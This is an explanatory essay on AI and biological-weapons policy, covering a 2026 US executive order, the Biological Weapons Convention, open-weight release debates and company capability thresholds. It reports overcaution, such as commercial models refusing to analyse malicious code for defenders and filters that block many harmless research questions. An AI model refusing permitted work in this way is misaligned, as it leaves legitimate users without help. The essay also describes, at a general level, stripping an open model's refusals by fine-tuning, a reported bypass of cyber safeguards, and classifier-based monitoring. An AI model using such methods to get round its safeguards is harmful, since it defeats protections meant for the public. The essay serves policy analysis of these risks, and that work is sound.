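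Under the order, security agencies develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they select with officials. This is meant to let operators of important systems find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

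The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. News coverage often described it as a period before public release (for example, Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

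The 2026 order does not mention biology, so it would not cover a model that gave expert help with viruses but was poor at hacking. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) suggests that similar arrangements could follow for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Those arrangements would probably need a different design. Thirty days of early access is useful in cybersecurity because defenders can use the model to find flaws and can often fix them within that time. A population's vulnerability to a virus has no equivalent fix, and a month's notice is little help when a new drug takes years to reach patients. In biology, early access would be useful mainly if the government could require better safeguards or delay the release, and the order provides for neither.

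Another likely reason for the difference is that a model's hacking ability is easier to test than its biological uplift. Officials can give a model a piece of software and see whether it breaks in, but no test of biological uplift is as quick or conclusive.

The NSA's threshold has one advantage over Biden's, which is that it depends on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it. But the NSA's test is classified, so it is much harder to dispute than Biden's thresholds, which anyone could read. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing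 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Amodei wanted the executive order to make tests compulsory, including tests for biological weapons. Axios described Anthropic's wider package of proposals as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. The administration denied even a weaker form of supervision. The White House wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", as quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

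### Does restraint hand the lead to China?

When Trump postponed the order in May, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Supporters of this race argument add that Americans would be less safe if China had the most capable AI, because China would set the terms on which everyone else used the technology and might use it for weapons.

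The time lost depends heavily on the kind of restraint. A government that examines a finished model for 30 days delays sales, but the company can keep training its next model. A halt to development would shorten the country's lead by a day for every day it lasted, unless rivals stopped too. The argument that restraint lets rivals catch up is therefore much stronger against slowing development than against testing before release. In May 2026 Trump used it against an order whose final version only invited companies to share their models.

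Some people who accept that the United States is in an AI race still want the government to regulate models. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* calls American dominance essential and warns that excessive regulation could slow medicine as well as AI. But it also argues that voluntary safeguards are vulnerable to competitive pressure, because a careful company may lose business to a careless one. It recommends that licensed private auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards on frontier models, and that the United States later extend the system abroad through treaties. A rule that applied to every American developer would keep them from competing with one another by cutting corners, though it would not affect a Chinese company selling to the same customers.

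*Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* (Goldsmith, 2026) argues that, unlike most things countries compete over, a biological attack would hurt both China and the United States. Any individual or group could use open models to cause harm, and a contagious disease would not stay in the country where it began. The paper therefore proposes that the two countries exchange intelligence on dangerous uses of open models and agree on standards for screening laboratory work. This is more urgent because Chinese companies release capable open-weight models, which American rules alone cannot control.

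A shared danger gives both countries a reason to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will. Each would benefit from the other's restraint without having to restrain itself. Each may also suspect the other of having a secret weapons programme, and so see it as the source of the threat rather than a partner against it. Governments have faced this problem for half a century under an existing treaty, and their record is discouraging.

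### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and nearly every country has joined. Members promise never to develop or stockpile biological weapons. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, the convention has no inspectorate and no agreed way to verify compliance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls it a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining.

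Countries spent years negotiating a verification system, but the United States refused to support the resulting proposal in 2001, and talks have made little progress since. Some experts now doubt that verification is possible. Vaccine factories use much the same equipment and methods as weapons factories, so an inspector could see everything in the building and still not know what its owners intended.

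Trump appeared to reverse the American position on 23 September 2025. He told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI ...". He linked the idea to the COVID-19 pandemic, which he blamed on reckless experiments overseas. Russia called the idea "brilliant". The proposal treated AI as a way to counter biological weapons and placed no restrictions on AI models.

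Fluegel thought diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about the technical details. For instance, AI could search public information for signs of secret programmes or help poorer countries complete the voluntary reports that members submit about their activities. A president eager to export American technology might support such work even if full verification proved impossible.

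The main obstacle is that the convention lacks an agreed right of inspection, which only its members can grant. An AI system can compare shipping records, scientific papers and satellite images faster than people can, and it might detect a suspicious pattern that they would miss. But the pattern may have an innocent explanation, and the system has no authority to obtain better evidence if a government refuses to open a laboratory or hands over false data.

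Very little came of the proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an account by a long-time observer of the convention's meetings, reports that the United States published no plan and submitted no working paper. On 15 December 2025 American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed possible uses of AI, including help with voluntary reports, early detection of incidents and better DNA screening. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph, without connecting it to AI. The officials avoided detailed questions about how AI-based verification would work. The members' annual meeting sat only on that day, because Russia had blocked its agenda.

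Members of the Biological Weapons Convention gave their working group three more weeks of talks in 2026. By the end of its August session, the group had made progress on a proposed body to review new science and technology, but countries still disagreed about controls on the transfer of biological materials and equipment. The group had only five negotiating days left to complete its recommendations for a major conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and that AI was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

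### Why James Lewis thinks an agreement is out of reach

An agreement to limit AI itself would face the same difficulties and some new ones. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) argues that calls for such an agreement are disconnected from reality. He says Cold War arms control worked because American and Soviet leaders, who remembered the Second World War and had come close to nuclear war over Cuba, shared a fear and agreed that they had to address it. He sees no comparable agreement about AI. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to believe that it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear.

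Lewis also expects China to use negotiations to slow the United States. He writes that in earlier talks on conventional weapons, China proposed limits that would have covered American weapons but not its own. Russia, Europe and perhaps India would also want to take part, which would make agreement harder. The dual-use problem would remain as well. Past negotiators even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological agents.

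Lewis's case is strongest on political will and weaker on the weapons themselves. He describes them as easy to create but hard to use, though Aum Shinrikyo's failure and the Active Site trial both suggest that they are also hard to make. He says that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001. He is right that an attacker might infect his own side and that AI doesn't change this. That risk may deter a government or a group with territory to protect, but it is less likely to deter someone who doesn't care who dies.

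Lewis's objections also apply mainly to formal limits on AI, and Goldsmith is asking for something narrower. China and the United States could warn each other about a terrorist group without slowing their own AI companies or opening their laboratories to inspectors, and the warned country would have its own reasons to act. Such cooperation needs much less trust than a treaty and would leave both countries free to build and release whatever models they liked.

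## Whether open-weight models should be released

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but copies were circulating freely online within weeks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites the episode as a sign that limits on who may hold weights are hard to enforce.

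Removing a published model's safeguards is also cheap. In a joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost for one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. An open-weight model's refusals therefore do little to stop a determined attacker, and the danger depends mostly on what the model can do without them.

All of this applies to scams and hacking as much as to biology. Biological weapons became the main argument against release because a single success could kill a great many people, and because defenders gain less from having the same tool. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that in the summer of 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in after American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The defenders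 could use the model immediately, but biology offers few such quick uses.

Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had already added considerably to the problem of fake sexual images of real people, while the evidence that open models add to biological risk was thin. The biological case against release rests on how bad the worst outcome would be and on the fact that a release cannot be undone.

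### The marginal-risk reply

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a method for assessing open models. Several of the 25 authors worked for companies that publish or host such models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but opponents of release could use the method too.

The framework for assessing how much risk open models add has six steps. An analyst first specifies the attacker, the attacker's resources and the plan. Second, the analyst estimates the risk of such an attack without open models, and third, lists existing defences, which in biology would include DNA synthesis screening. Fourth, the analyst looks for evidence that open models increase the risk that remains. Fifth, the analyst considers how easily society could strengthen its defences against that increase, and sixth, states the assumptions behind the estimate, such as how quickly models will improve.

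A risk study that skips steps can make a finding look more alarming than it is. One 2023 study showed that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues reply that the same information was on the internet, so the finding did not establish any added risk. They examined seven studies of different kinds of misuse and judged six incomplete, including the one on biology. They add that an incomplete study's conclusion may still be right, but supporters of open release sometimes treat a lack of evidence for added risk as evidence that there is none.

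Much of the disagreement about an open model's marginal risk comes from the choice of baseline, even among people who agree on what the model can do. A capable open model might give a beginner substantially more help than a search engine. Its added risk over a closed model depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and in the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, about nine in ten participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. Releasing the model adds almost no risk if anyone can already download an equally capable one.

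A trial with more groups than those run so far could settle part of this. The first group would have only the internet, the second the best open model already available, the third the new model with its refusals removed, and the fourth a closed model with working safeguards. If the third group did no better than the second, the marginal-risk case for release would be strong. If the third did much better than the fourth, the safeguards would be blocking help that open release would make available.

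In the Active Site trial, beginners had access to leading closed models without their safety classifiers, which is close to what an open-weight model of equal ability would offer. The models showed no clear benefit in the laboratory, though the result was also compatible with a large increase in success. This is modest evidence in favour of releasing models as capable as those of mid-2025, and much weaker evidence about later ones.

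Trials with students cannot show whether real attackers would choose open models to avoid being watched. Anthropic could report five suspicious users in the autumn of 2026 because it could see their requests. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen those requests. The marginal risk of open models is therefore hard to measure both before and after release.

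Even a complete analysis using Kapoor and colleagues' method would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. They acknowledge that the method cannot be used to weigh added risk against the benefits of openness, and that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### The 2024 decision to monitor

Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises on communications policy, published the report in July 2024. It adopted the marginal-risk approach and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing danger and be ready to act on them.

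The government never imposed restrictions, and Trump's 2025 action plan encouraged open models. Some monitoring continued. On 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3 model, the American and British government testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The assessment was about hacking. Moonshot uploaded the full weights four days later, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

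The NTIA's plan depended on the US government being able to restrict any model it was worried about. By 2026, many of the most capable open-weight models were Chinese, so the government could not restrict them.

### OpenAI's test of its own open model

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, in August 2025. Developers had usually assessed such models by how often they refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can change. They therefore tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

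They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained it further in biology and web browsing. The tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, troubleshooting and written questions about biological threats. The nonprofit SecureBio helped run four more tests.

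According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" capability threshold in biology, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that a model meets the High threshold if it gives beginners meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than the tools available in 2021 did. Because that baseline is fixed, being similar to rival models does not keep a model below the threshold. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model fell below it. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than the company's closed o3 model on one test and lower on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, the two models scored about the same. The altered model was also still worse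 than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

This conclusion relied on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below the High threshold, despite o3's strong virology scores. Only weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The company was therefore releasing a model fairly close to a threshold whose exact position it did not know. The Active Site trial, which included o3, later gave some support to OpenAI's judgement of o3.

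For the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most tests, at least one of them matched or nearly matched the version OpenAI planned to release. The altered version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest, and on SecureBio's tests it beat a DeepSeek model with web access by about three to five points. But OpenAI had not given the other developers' models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably understated how dangerous they could become. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and reported that this finding contributed to the decision to release it.

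### How a comparison becomes a reason to release

When a competitor publishes a model, the High threshold stays the same, but the comparison with other open models changes. Suppose a company's model gets a worrying score on a virology test. If no open model comes close, the score is a reason to withhold the model. But if a rival releases an equally capable open model the following week, withholding the company's model would probably achieve little. A careless release by one developer therefore makes a later release by another easier to justify, and the second model then becomes part of the baseline against which a third is judged.

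Small increases in risk can accumulate across releases. In a hypothetical case where each new model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the best open model before it, every developer could truthfully describe its own contribution as small. After ten releases, though, the attacker would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. OpenAI judged gpt-oss acceptable on both measures, so its decision did not depend only on the comparison with rivals. The decision would be harder for a model that reached the High threshold after its rivals had done so.

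The marginal-risk argument can justify releasing a model that matches what people can already download, but not one that is well ahead, a limit its supporters do not always mention. If Anthropic published the weights of its most capable model, the added risk would include the risk from every capability that existing open models lack.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The small gap suggests that the release added little new ability, but it can also be alarming, because almost all the ability that this test measures became available without any safeguard OpenAI could enforce.

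Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one possible safeguard that would still work after a model is released. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved several biological datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model without the same cuts. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported better results from more thorough filtering, though in much smaller models. If their approach works on frontier models, developers could release models that have most of their usual abilities but lack the most dangerous knowledge. Those models might also lack some of the knowledge that vaccine researchers need.

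### Chinese models in late 2026

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a prominent coding leaderboard within a day of its introduction, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Chinese open-weight models are also popular. Hall cites a Mozilla report that they made up seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models.

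The best recent measurements of how far open models trail closed ones are of hacking ability. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months. In November Moonshot published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It performed about as well on three new hacking tests as a closed Anthropic model from June, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

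Public evidence on biology is older. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that DeepSeek's R1 model scored 38.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. Those figures appear in a Chinese translation of its report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). R1 came out in January 2025, so its score is weak evidence about the newest models. CNAS also estimated that Chinese AI in general was three to 12 months behind American AI.

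Based on these estimates, people can probably now download models as capable in biology as those OpenAI thought needed extra safeguards. OpenAI began treating its strongest models as High in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models trail by no more than 12 months in biology, they reached a similar level by about July 2026. If the gap resembles the one in hacking, they did so between November 2025 and February 2026. This inference is rough, because nobody has shown that the biology and hacking gaps are the same, and OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution.

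Size still limits who can run open-weight models. Kimi K3 would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter, far more than a home computer has. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. An attacker could instead rent computers or use a company that hosts the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that such a company at least knows which model it is running and could monitor for misuse. Size will offer less protection as smaller models improve.

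### What the House chairmen asked for

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor). The companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen say such models are spreading because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

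The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, test them systematically and require records of the models in each product. They also want an American programme to build open-weight alternatives. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September.

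Biology is not prominent in the chairmen's case. None of the headings for the report's five findings or five groups of recommendations mentions it, and the main form of misuse discussed in the foreword is hacking. The foreword describes an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The other main concerns in the foreword are dependence on Chinese suppliers and the copying of American models.

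That emphasis helps explain how the chairmen can oppose Chinese open models and ask for more American ones. Replacing a Chinese model with an American one reduces the risk that Beijing could influence software inside American companies, but not the risk that a terrorist could download a capable biology assistant, because American weights are just as easy to copy and alter. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would not stop an attacker from downloading one either. The recommendations are consistent as industrial and security policy, but they would do little about biological misuse unless the American programme also limited what its own models could do in biology.

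CNAS (2026) connects Chinese AI to biological weapons and treats open-weight release as one of the ways the risks spread. It recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. Such an assessment could warn hospitals, DNA suppliers and police, but it would come too late to prevent downloads.

Limits could also come from China. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that commentators have predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would make its companies close their models, yet the releases have continued. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI but also warned about the technology's advance. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which includes biological threats among its unacceptable outcomes. Under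 this voluntary framework, developers should act on lower levels of measured danger before publishing weights than before offering a closed service, because they cannot add protections once the weights are public.

### Concentration of power

Some opponents of restriction object more to the power it would leave with a few companies than to its effect on safety. In Hall's article, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questions leaving the most powerful systems with a handful of firms. He also doubts that restraining American developers would keep comparable models from attackers elsewhere, which is a version of the race argument.

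Kapoor and colleagues explain that the developer of a closed model has the power to decide alone what it will answer, and everyone who builds on the model must accept that decision. Many products may then share the same flaws. With open weights, a hospital or university can choose different rules and keep the model running even if its developer stops supporting it.

The companies that warn about open models also have money at stake. According to The Edge Singapore, American AI laboratories say that Chinese models trained on their systems' outputs may not stop users from making a biological weapon, but nearly free Chinese models also threaten the revenue the laboratories need to pay for data centres. Their claims could still be true, but this financial interest is a reason to test them independently. OpenAI's 2025 study shows that a company can still reach a conclusion that favours openness.

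Openness also spreads power less widely than its supporters sometimes suggest. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models cost around $6 million in computing at early 2024 prices. The supply of advanced chips remains concentrated whether or not weights are released, and users of an open model still depend on a large developer for the next version. The House chairmen report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

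A government might avoid part of the problem by restricting the release of only those models above a certain level of biological ability, while requiring companies to give qualified researchers access to them. But deciding who qualifies would be difficult. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies already offer special access for research on defending computer systems, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Biologists who study how viruses become dangerous could have the same trouble getting access, and a restriction on open weights would leave them with fewer alternatives.

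## When companies restrict their own models

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after concluding that the model fell below its High threshold in biology. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a closed model without being confident that it fell below such a threshold, but they ran extra safeguards on their own servers.

A capability threshold pairs a level of ability with a promise about what the company will do when a model reaches it. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the level is the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical training in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that reach it need protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Until May 2025, Anthropic released every model under ASL-2, which relied mainly on training the model to refuse dangerous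 requests.

Under the policy described in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model needs the stronger safeguards if it has reached the threshold or if the company has not yet established that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. A company that waited for proof of danger would probably act too late, because laboratory trials have been slow and inconclusive. The company can also remove an unnecessary filter that inconveniences biologists, but nobody can reverse an attack that a missing filter might have contributed to.

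Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests a model, including versions without safety training, and writes a report. A second internal team criticises the report, and outside experts comment on the results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide which protections the model needs. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, also see the evidence, but the company does not need outside approval for its decision.

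### The trial of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic paid outside participants to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They worked in groups of eight to ten and had up to two days. One group had only the internet, while others also had Claude Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The Opus 4 average was 2.53 times the internet-only average, but every participant still made critical errors.

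Anthropic's analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times the control score and significant additional risk at five times. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with groups this small. Each of the two averages had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so if both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

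The trial could not have reached the five-fold threshold. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with Opus 4 would have produced a ratio of only four. Anthropic's alternative measure of significant risk, a gap of 80 percentage points, was also impossible because the largest possible gap was 75. The trial could have failed to rule out significant risk, but no result could have shown it by either measure.

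The other tests disagreed with one another:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line |
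| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |

Beating the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test did not by itself determine a model's safety level. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had also beaten them, and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2. Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 for three days and found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also that it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

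Anthropic had decided to use the new safeguards before it had the 2.5-fold result that people often cite as the reason for them. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it chose, partly to get practice, to apply ASL-3 to its next top model even if it had not yet shown that the model needed those safeguards. The trial mattered because it gave Anthropic no reason to reverse that decision.

Laboratory evidence was weaker. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures. Those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, though everyone did surprisingly well. The larger Active Site trial, which included Opus 4, later found no clear advantage either. Anthropic had said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. Instead it extended them to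 later models, and by February 2026 Sonnet 4 was the most capable model it still offered without them.

### What ASL-3 required

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block those that match a list of prohibited uses. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's advisers thought a model would be most useful to an attacker through repeated help over a long project, so the company designed the classifiers to interrupt that kind of help, not to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. Slower systems review conversations afterwards, and the company pays outsiders who find and report weaknesses.

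ASL-3 also includes protections against theft, because a stolen model would be as hard to control as an open-weight one. Anthropic lists more than 100 security measures, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. These measures are meant to stop criminals and terrorists more than governments. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026).

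The threshold could have stopped development, because Anthropic's policy at the time was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. But the company had prepared the protections in advance, so it could release Opus 4 as soon as it decided to apply them. It also kept working on more capable models. An April 2026 revision to the policy clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it.

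### OpenAI's "High" label

In 2025 OpenAI promised not to release any model that crossed its High threshold without strong safeguards, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears 'High' Capability Threshold in Biology*. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. This was the first product the company treated as High in biology, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025).

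ChatGPT Agent's test scores differed less from o3's than its risk label did. It answered four of ten questions correctly on one difficult biology benchmark, while o3 averaged 1.5, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. ChatGPT Agent also avoided an error that had made earlier models fail a test about acquiring pathogens. On other tests it did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had placed below the threshold. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the two models as similar overall.

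Perhaps o3 was already close to the threshold and the agent crossed it because it could carry out tasks. OpenAI may also have found it easier to apply the label once its safeguards were ready. Anthropic followed a similar sequence, and neither company's first activation shows what it would do if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards existed.

OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. According to an announcement quoted in *GPT Agent is standing by*, OpenAI trained the agent to be careful with dual-use requests, ran classifiers and monitors on all traffic, and set up a process for acting against users who broke the rules. In the *GPT-5* system card, it then applied the same label, in nearly the same words, to the reasoning version of its next main model. Millions of people could use both products, but the label would be a much greater obstacle to an open-weight release.

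The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security nonprofit, praised OpenAI for acting without waiting for definitive evidence. But in *Risky Business*, it also asked how the company would vet researchers who needed fuller access and how quickly it would notice misuse.

### A broader filter instead of a later release

Concerns about biological misuse came closest to delaying a frontier model in June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly because of its hacking ability. It now wanted to release a model of the same class to everyone. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was no longer sure its narrow biological filter was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups as well as beginners, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed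 specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus used to deliver gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task.

Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5, the public version, passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and told users when this happened. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months". Anthropic chose to give up most biological uses for a while so that programmers, lawyers and other users could have the model immediately.

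Cybersecurity concerns caused the other delays of 2026. Three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the concern was a reported way around the cybersecurity safeguards. The company later restored access. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

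Axios also reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger system known as Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests the model might be too specialised for general use or too dangerous to release, but Anthropic has not cited biology as a reason. The company still benefits from Model 2 by using it internally. These companies restricted what the public could do with the biological abilities of models they had already built, but none appears to have delayed or withheld an entire model because of biology.

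### The threshold that changed before the launch

By 2026 Anthropic had a second biological threshold, for models that could help create new weapons potentially far more destructive than past pandemics. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups such help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the danger from new weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the danger from known ones "very low but not negligible".

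On 26 May Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Two weeks later, in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below the revised threshold, but acknowledged that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. On a plain reading, Mythos 5 would have met the old definition.

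Anthropic said the new wording better described the danger it had in mind. A group that gets useful advice may still need expert virologists, and a model that replaces those virologists is a more serious problem. But Mowshowitz argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a threshold when a model is about to reach it, because a threshold is meant to settle the response in advance. He also expects companies to take precautions against an obviously dangerous model even when the wording does not require it.

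Anthropic's conduct fits both of his expectations. The company made the threshold harder to reach and, two weeks later, released Fable 5 with the broadest biological filter it had ever used. Users were probably no less protected, but Anthropic can relax a voluntary filter without having to explain why a threshold no longer applies.

It is also becoming harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had nearly perfect scores on most public biology benchmarks, so these benchmarks cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* later found that Anthropic had added no new automated tests for novel weapons since at least 28 May. It also estimated that in one biological design task, human participants had two to ten times the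 model's resources. If so, the comparison may have made Mythos 5.1 look weaker than it was.

### What researchers lose

Vaccine researchers sometimes have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, so their questions can look like an attacker's. Attackers are also rare, so even an accurate filter can block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one biology question in a million comes from an attacker, and a filter stops 99% of dangerous questions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. The filter would block about 10,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one.

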